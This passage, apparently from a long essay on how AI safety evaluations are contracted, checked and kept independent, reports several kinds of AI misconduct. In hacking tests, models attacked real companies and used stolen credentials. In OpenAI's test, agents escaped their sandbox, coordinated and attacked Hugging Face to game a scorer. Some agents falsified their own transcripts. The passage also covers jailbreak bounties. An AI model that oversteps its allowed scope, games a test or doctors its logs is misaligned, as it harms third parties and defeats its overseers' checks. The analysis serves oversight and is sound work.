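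When testers find real flaws, planted ones can also help estimate how many they missed. If they find eight out of ten planted flaws and four real ones, the best guess is that there were 4/0.8 = 5 real flaws, so they missed one. This assumes that the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the planted flaws were obvious, the estimate of missed flaws will be much too low.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested methods for auditing AI by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. A developer could use models with planted flaws to check a contractor before relying on its clean reports. If the check is meant to reassure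 outsiders, somebody other than the developer should plant the flaw, because the developer could make it easy to find or reveal the answer.

Another check is to have a second team repeat the test. If each team independently misses a flaw 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time. In practice the improvement is usually smaller, especially if the second team has the same background and uses the same methods. The overlap between their findings can also help estimate how many flaws remain.

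Even skilled people often find different flaws, so the buyer shouldn't assume that the first team was lazy just because the second found something new. In the browser data, fewer than one in ten flaws in the versions in general use had a second, independent report. Quick repairs account for some of this, since nobody can rediscover a flaw that has been fixed.

Full logs let a reviewer see what the testers tried, which is especially useful when they found nothing. Tests of language models are easy to log because the requests and answers are already text. A reviewer could notice that a team spent three days rewording one attack, or stopped as soon as a request failed. But testers may produce long logs of pointless attempts if their pay depends on the amount of activity, so someone with relevant expertise has to read at least a sample.

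An outside evaluator may not want to give its logs to the developer, because the developer could use them to train the next model to pass the same tests. OpenAI gives some evaluators access with "zero-data retention", meaning it does not keep their requests. The evaluator then has to keep its own records, which a trusted third party could inspect.

### Bounties for AI models

Anthropic had tested its safeguards with bounties before its 2026 jailbreak contest. In one early programme, participants tried to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants. According to an unofficial summary of the paper, they spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, despite a reward of up to $15,000.

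In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version of the system to the public for a week and challenged participants to pass eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. This shows that a developer can safely infer little about a new version from thousands of hours of unsuccessful attacks on an old one. It does not prove that the earlier testers missed a flaw, because the two versions differed.

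OpenAI's bounty for biological risks, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five test questions. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. A higher reward should attract more effort, but an outsider cannot interpret a lack of winners without knowing how many people took part and how long they spent trying.

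Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies that dealt with AI usually accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026) also criticises AI companies for restricting reports to narrow categories of security flaw. These policies do little to encourage outsiders to look for the failures that safety evaluators care most about.

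### Flaws without a clean fix

When someone reports a flaw in a browser, an engineer can usually change the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak exploits something a model has learned, so there may be no line of code to change. The developer can retrain the model or add a classifier, but this often makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chance would be lower.

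In a bug bounty for jailbreaks, it is hard to decide what counts as a new finding. If a developer pays for every reworded jailbreak, testers can collect several rewards for the same idea. If it refuses to pay for variations, testers have little reason to check whether the developer's repair works. A developer could pay a smaller reward for an attack that gets past a recent repair, but the two sides might still disagree about whether it was the same attack.

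The developer and the outside tester may also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Piao and colleagues note that such disputes already frustrate people who report ordinary software flaws. The seriousness of a dangerous answer from an AI may depend on whether it is correct, whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere, and whether a novice could use it. A developer that makes this judgment alone can save money and avoid embarrassment by calling the flaw minor.

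OpenAI's five fixed questions avoid some of these arguments, because a prompt wins the full reward only if it gets the model to answer all five. But the company decides whether to pay anything for a partial success. The questions also direct testers towards one kind of failure, and a tester who discovers a different danger may earn nothing. The developer could instead let an outside panel grade unusual findings, but would have to find biologists who can judge the answers and whom it trusts to see them.

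## Divided responsibility: the security failures of 2026 in contracted and in-house tests

A safety test can itself cause harm if the testers fail to contain the model. In 2026, models that developers were testing for hacking skill broke into real companies' systems. In some cases a contractor had built the test environment, and in another the developer ran the test in-house. Economists had already studied a similar problem in companies that hire outside firms to protect their computer networks.

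### Double moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when someone takes too little care because others bear part of the loss and cannot see how careful that person is. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) describes hiring a technology supplier as a textbook case, because the client cannot observe how much the supplier invests in its defences after they sign the contract. Clients usually rely on contract terms, certificates and periodic audits instead.

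The client can be careless too. In 2013, hackers stole more than 100 million customer records from the retailer Target. According to *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019), Target's security supplier, FireEye, had apparently detected the attack and warned Target, which failed to act. Economists use the term "double moral hazard" for cases like this, where security depends on both sides and neither can see the other's effort.

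Suppose that an escape from a test would cost a developer 100 units and has a 12% chance of happening if nobody checks the test environment. The developer and its contractor can each run a check that costs 3 units and lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. Each check saves 5 units on average, so both are worth doing. Under their contract, the contractor will refund a share of any loss.

- If the refund is more than 60%, the contractor saves more than 3 units by checking, so it checks. The developer saves less than 2 and does not.
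- If the refund is less than 40%, the developer checks and the contractor does not.
- If the refund is 50%, each saves 2.5 units by checking, so neither does.

An equal split would work if a check cost only 2 units. But in most real work each side chooses how much effort to make, and any split discourages at least one side. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) shows that no refund amount can bring out the best level of effort from both sides. In the simplest version of the proof, the client makes the full effort only if it gets no refund, and the supplier only if it refunds the whole loss.

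### Contracts that give both sides a reason to take care

Lee and colleagues' solution is for the client that suffers a breach to bear its own loss and for the supplier to pay an equal amount to its other clients. In the example, the developer and the contractor would then each save 5 units by checking, so both would check. Paying an unrelated third party would work less well, because the supplier and its clients would have no reason to agree to a contract that gives their money to an outsider.

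Companies do not seem to write such contracts. Hui, Ke and colleagues looked at the published terms of eight security suppliers and found no terms that involved other clients. Most suppliers offered a refund if something went wrong, often on condition that the client had done its part, such as keeping its contact details up to date. The refunds were small. Dell SecureWorks, for example, returned one-thirtieth of the monthly charge for several services. A refund that small would give a supplier little reason to prevent a loss like Target's $148 million.

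Their own proposal keeps the condition and makes the refund much larger. The supplier compensates the client for a breach only if the client's effort reached an agreed threshold. In the example, a developer that skips its check would bear an expected loss of 7 units even if the contractor did its own check, so the developer pays 3 units to do the check. The contractor must then refund the whole loss, and its check reduces the expected refund from 7 units to 2, so it checks too. Somebody must establish after a breach what the client did, so the client needs to keep good records. The proposal works better than Lee and colleagues' contract if the supplier can pay only a limited amount.

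None of these contracts deals with harm to people outside the contract. If the developer and contractor together bore only 40 of the 100 units of harm and outsiders bore the rest, each check would save the two companies just 2 units. They would skip both checks however they divided the loss, unless a court or regulator made them bear more of it.

Someone also has to detect breaches, and many companies hire one supplier for both prevention and detection. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) shows that this gives the supplier a strong reason not to put effort into detection. Hiring a second supplier for detection reduces that problem, but it creates new conflicts of interest and loses the benefits of doing the two jobs together, so the result may be worse. The paper proposes a third kind of contract that improves on both in several respects.

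Sharing a supplier has another drawback. In *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012), a compulsory security standard makes a supplier work harder but also encourages it to take on more clients, and a failure at the supplier can then affect all of them. A high standard can leave society worse off, and auditing the supplier may increase the loss.

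These results come from mathematical models, so they indicate where to look for trouble and cannot establish what caused a particular incident.

### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic hires Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, to build some of its cybersecurity evaluations. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the companies, Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, and neither company noticed.

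Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. The two companies that Anthropic had made contact with before publication had not noticed the attacks.

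Anthropic looked for these incidents only because OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. Anthropic began searching its 141,006 relevant runs on July 23 and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs. This first search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January, and which went unnoticed for about seven months.

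Either company could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic said that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Checking beforehand was probably the better option. Only about one run in 23,500 led to an incident, so a reviewer reading a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Testing the connection could have found the fault before any model used it.

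Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's side. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names do not belong to real companies, but it missed a little-known website. Irregular says developers usually want results from at least thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Its monitoring software had trouble telling real attacks from the ones the models were supposed to carry out, and the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it.

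The two accounts do not fully match. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of the three incidents it first disclosed. Irregular may have been thinking mainly of the attack on the company with the matching name, the incident it discusses in most detail. It also says that this incident reveals nothing notable about any model's behaviour, but Anthropic came to disagree.

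In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mostly operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When it recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

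Both companies therefore contributed to the cause. Irregular controlled the connection, Anthropic wrote the false statement in the prompt, and only Anthropic could change how its models behaved. A contract that made Irregular pay for all the losses would have given Anthropic less reason to write accurate prompts and improve its models' behavior, as the theory predicts.

But it is hard to tell whether double moral hazard was the cause. The companies have not published their contract, and people can misunderstand each other even when both sides are trying hard. If one check of the connection would have been enough, the companies also had the simpler problem of agreeing who would do it, which they could have solved with one line in a written plan, without any refund. Irregular now intends to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

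### Anthropic's new rules for outside testers

Anthropic had made a large effort to improve its security a few months earlier, redirecting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts after a test and relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain its models.

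After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

- Run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before each evaluation.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot complete its task often looks for other ways to do so.
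- State in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction and not as a claim about the environment.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own evaluations. These practices address most of what went wrong with Irregular, and they would make it easier to establish after an incident who had failed to do what. Hui, Ke and colleagues' contract requires that information, but Anthropic's description does not mention any payment.

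The practices could also lead developers to use the same few firms, as Hui, Hui and Yue warn, if only a few can meet Anthropic's requirements. Irregular's error had already affected several of its customers. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* links the company's environments to breaches by OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Sharing a supplier saves money when a test can be reused, but a mistake in the test can then affect every customer that uses it. A supplier that learns of a fault from one customer can also fix it for all of them, so the best arrangement may be a few shared suppliers that must tell every customer about an incident promptly.

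### OpenAI's in-house test

OpenAI's most serious incident of the summer happened in a test that it ran itself. In early July, it set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They included agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent internal prototype. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the prototype was mainly responsible for the incident and was never meant for release.

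The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of an unintentional flaw in the benchmark. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. So even this in-house test depended partly on the quality of the benchmark developers' work.

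Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

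OpenAI ran this test without a contractor, so there was no chance of a misunderstanding with one. It had the authority to stop the test at any time, and its staff could read the agents' transcripts without anyone's permission. But it still needed people and software to read them, and the transcripts were so numerous and long that outside investigators later had to rely heavily on AI to do so.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

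OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and estimated the value of that use at about $400,000.

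The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could describe in detail how the agents had cooperated, and found that some had learned to falsify small parts of their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. Anyone who relies on logs to check a test, as a developer might with a contractor, could be misled by such changes.

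OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events up to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. METR called the AI agents that did much of its analysis "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

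The result is good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own report to explain that failure. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate the report's main findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

Anthropic has agreed to a longer investigation by METR of the four incidents in Irregular's environments. METR will have eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms should make it easier to find out how Anthropic missed the problem, but they cover only Anthropic's staff and records, and Irregular shared in the misunderstanding.

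### What the incidents have in common

Another incident happened during a test run by UK AISI, which is neither a contractor nor an in-house team. UK AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and reported on August 4 that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. In a separate safety test, a Meta model hacked a real company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

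| Test | Who built or ran it | Internet access | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises | Irregular built the environments | Open by mistake | Anthropic's later search, up to seven months afterwards |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | OpenAI | Restricted, but the agents got out | OpenAI realised at least a week after the first problematic behaviour |
| UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Allowed on purpose | UK AISI reported the incident itself |

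Outsourcing cannot be the only cause, since tests failed under all three arrangements. The developers had also removed or reduced the models' usual safeguards in the Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI tests, so containment depended more on the test environment. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the actions in its July incidents.

The incidents do not show which arrangement is safer. Nobody has published how many comparable tests developers ran in-house and through contractors, and some incidents may remain undiscovered. The best available comparison comes from Anthropic, which ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent in-house evaluations. It found that models had used faults in several sandboxes, but none of these cases had led to harm outside the sandbox. All four of Anthropic's known break-ins came from the environments of one contractor, Irregular.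 This is some evidence that Anthropic contained its own tests better, but one contractor is a small sample, and Irregular's exercises may have been harder to contain than the average in-house test.

Detection times are also misleading. OpenAI found out much sooner than Anthropic, but its agents took about 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, and Hugging Face noticed. A quieter attack from the same environment might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

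The differences between the failures are more useful. The Anthropic incidents began with one company not knowing something that the other knew or could easily have found out. A written plan and a test of the connection would probably have prevented them. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that the company had put in place, so a better contract could not have helped. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and someone watching the agents as they worked.

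A separate detection team could help with both contracted and in-house tests. Cezar and colleagues' argument about suppliers may also apply within a company, because employees who design a test have little to gain from discovering that it failed. A developer's security staff could monitor both kinds of test in the same way. They would need to know what each test allowed, or they would face the flood of alarms that Irregular describes.

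### When a supplier is the weak point

A developer that shares an unreleased model with an evaluator also relies on the evaluator's security. If five evaluators each have an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. The danger is greatest when the evaluator has a version without safeguards, which criminals would find more useful than the public version.

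METR had two security incidents in 2026, although its security controls had contributed to a SOC 2 certification, which companies use to reassure clients about their security. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to one developer's public models. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written application exposed the server to the internet (METR, 2026). The attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before METR realised that the extra usage was not part of an evaluation.

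The thieves got no access to unreleased models or confidential information, so the developer's loss was smaller than it might have been. But the episode has some features of double moral hazard. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill that could have revealed the theft and no natural limit on its spending. METR also could not cap spending on the key. An alarm on either side could have caught the theft early, but in the end METR had to tell the developer about it.

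In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models spent weeks probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some output from non-public models. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had probed that part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or taken anything.

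METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it could. Larger organisations can have similar problems. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. An attacker can target the staff and credentials of any organisation with access to a restricted model.

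A refund would do little to protect a developer in these cases. Few nonprofits could pay for the damage from a stolen model, and an evaluator that works for free has no fee to return. A developer can instead reduce the possible loss by giving each evaluator only the access a test requires, capping spending, canceling credentials when the test ends, or having the evaluator do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. Some of these measures make a test slower or less realistic, and a developer could use its worry about leaks to justify giving evaluators too little access to learn anything important.

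## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

A developer that decides how much an evaluator may see usually also chooses the evaluator, may pay it, and can choose another next time. People call an evaluator independent when it is free of some of this control, but they often don't say which part.

### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator has financial independence if its income does not depend on the developer or on the evaluation's result. It has organisational independence if the people it reviews cannot appoint or dismiss it, and editorial independence if they cannot change or suppress its report. Intellectual independence, which is harder to check, means that the evaluator chooses its own questions and methods and would accept evidence against the developer's view.

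| Kind | How an outsider can lack it | How an employee can have some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | One developer provides most of a contractor's revenue | The employee earns a fixed cash salary, with no shares and no bonus for a release |
| Organisational | The developer can drop the contractor after one bad report | Only the board can dismiss the head of the employee's team |
| Editorial | The contract makes the findings confidential | The team can send its report to the board unaltered |
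| Intellectual | The contractor runs the developer's tests in the developer's way | The team's job is to argue against the company's official view |

A contractor can lack all four, but most evaluators have some and lack others. METR takes no money from developers, but Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team consists of employees, yet it wrote its own review of the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, so an outsider could see what the company's own critics thought.

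### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the regulator, and many hire a private firm to do it. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

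But the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which a plant could shop for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on what the report said. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

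Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random half of these came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
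- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants still under the old rules, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because auditors expected the regulator to pay less attention to readings in that range.

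Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants under the new rules were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the other plants. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

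The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, who paid them and how much, and how their work was checked all at the same time, and later added the bonus to the same package. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed, including whether central payment would have worked if plants had still chosen their auditors, or whether surprise checks would have been enough on their own. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus helped, but it doesn't come from the randomized comparison.

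They also argue that the parts depended on each other, as a simple example shows. Suppose an honest report gives an auditor a 50% chance of losing a client whose future business is worth 10 units, an expected loss of 5 units. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered and the auditor would then lose 30 units, the expected loss from lying is only 1.5 units.

- Under these conditions the auditor lies.
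- Random assignment removes the 5-unit cost of honesty. But the plant can still offer a bribe of 2, which is more than 1.5.
- Checks that raise the chance of discovery to 20% make lying cost 6. This is just enough to keep the auditor honest without random assignment, but it would fail if the client were worth 15.
- With random assignment and checks together, lying costs 6 and gains only the bribe of 2.

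A developer or regulator could not simply copy this system for AI. A college can repeat a pollution reading at the same outlet with the same equipment, and a second evaluator can repeat a benchmark run, but a second evaluator can't easily check whether an open-ended search that found nothing was honest and careful. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. If only two or three organisations can test a frontier model, a developer can easily anticipate which ones might be randomly assigned to it, and the assigned evaluator may have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

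The experiment also doesn't show who should pay for such a system, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. The plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, since the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI model may change much less if nobody can penalise the developer.

### Credit ratings and factory inspections

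Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this "issuer-pays" arrangement failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

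The gap between the two agencies' ratings grew with the money at stake. This is more suspicious than a gap alone, which could simply result from different methods. But valuable clients may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer if they had audited the factory before, and more if the team was better trained or more experienced. The study was observational, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others.

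The result for returning auditors poses a problem for AI evaluation, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. But Short and colleagues measured the effect for individual auditors, so an evaluation organisation with enough staff might keep working with one developer and change who leads each assessment.

### Boeing and PIP

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing selected, paid and supervised them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

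A committee of the US House of Representatives published the final report of its investigation in 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress later required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this role.

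An outside certifier failed just as badly with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European rules let a manufacturer choose and pay a private body to certify its quality system, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV inspected the factory repeatedly over more than a decade, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. Hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants by the time the French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures.

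TÜV said it was also a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

The case does not prove that TÜV was lenient to keep a client, because PIP could probably also have deceived an inspector it wasn't paying who announced each visit and relied on the documents the company supplied. An AI evaluator could guard against similar deception by checking that the model it tested is the one the developer released, and by choosing for itself which logs to read.

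Both cases became famous because they ended in disaster, so they aren't evidence of whether employees or outsiders fail more often. At Boeing, the regulator's representatives were afraid to speak, which a different reporting line might have helped prevent. At PIP, the certifier did not know what was happening, and independence would not have been enough without a better inspection method.

### Fees, donations and free access

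METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Other donors provide nearly all its income. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

METR does accept free use of the developers' models, in amounts it describes as significant. It used roughly $400,000 worth to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, about 0.6% of the $71 million. METR could easily have paid for that, so the free use probably threatens its independence less than its need for access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide.

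Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, accepts donations from developers' employees. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The policy denies donors editorial control and requires Transluce to disclose these percentages every year. It also bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But the percentages count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would leave out a former employee who still owns stock.

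Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market price. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that fair payment will help the field grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates. But Apollo can still hope for repeat business, the same incentive that seems to have led rating agencies to inflate credit ratings.

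An evaluator can also stay independent by not needing much from developers. A commenter compared evaluators to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who stayed quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron to keep a valuable client. Buck Shlegeris agreed that the tension between speaking out and keeping a client was concerning, but said that Redwood Research would survive if developers refused to deal with it. Such a group can speak more freely, but it often knows less about what developers do. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

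Developers could also pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Kalkar and colleagues develop this into a detailed plan in which developers would pay compulsory fees, and a separately governed administrator would select an evaluator, assign it to a developer and pay it. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the first evaluator could block its use.

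This is the closest proposal to the Gujarat system. It depends on compulsory contributions, because a voluntary fund can run out. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it placed in trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. A fund would also concentrate power in its administrator. If the administrator always chose evaluators with the same outlook, developers and critics would have no alternative.

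### Staff who change sides

People often move between developers and evaluators, and some people at each have close personal ties to the other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under the rules for financial auditors.

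The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who has just left, or who is negotiating for a job, can truthfully answer no.

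Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures that one evaluator in its autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. An evaluator's ties to a developer's competitor can also cause problems. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that either tie affected any findings.

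According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a strong argument against banning former employees, who bring knowledge that an evaluator would otherwise need months to acquire, but a much weaker one against disclosure. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could add a similar question with very little effort.

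An evaluator who is negotiating a job with the developer could gain by pleasing it. The evaluator's organisation could ask staff to report any such negotiations and take those who do off the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would also require a cooling-off period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. The longer this period, the fewer people with experience of frontier development will want to become evaluators.

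### Do evaluators belong to one movement?

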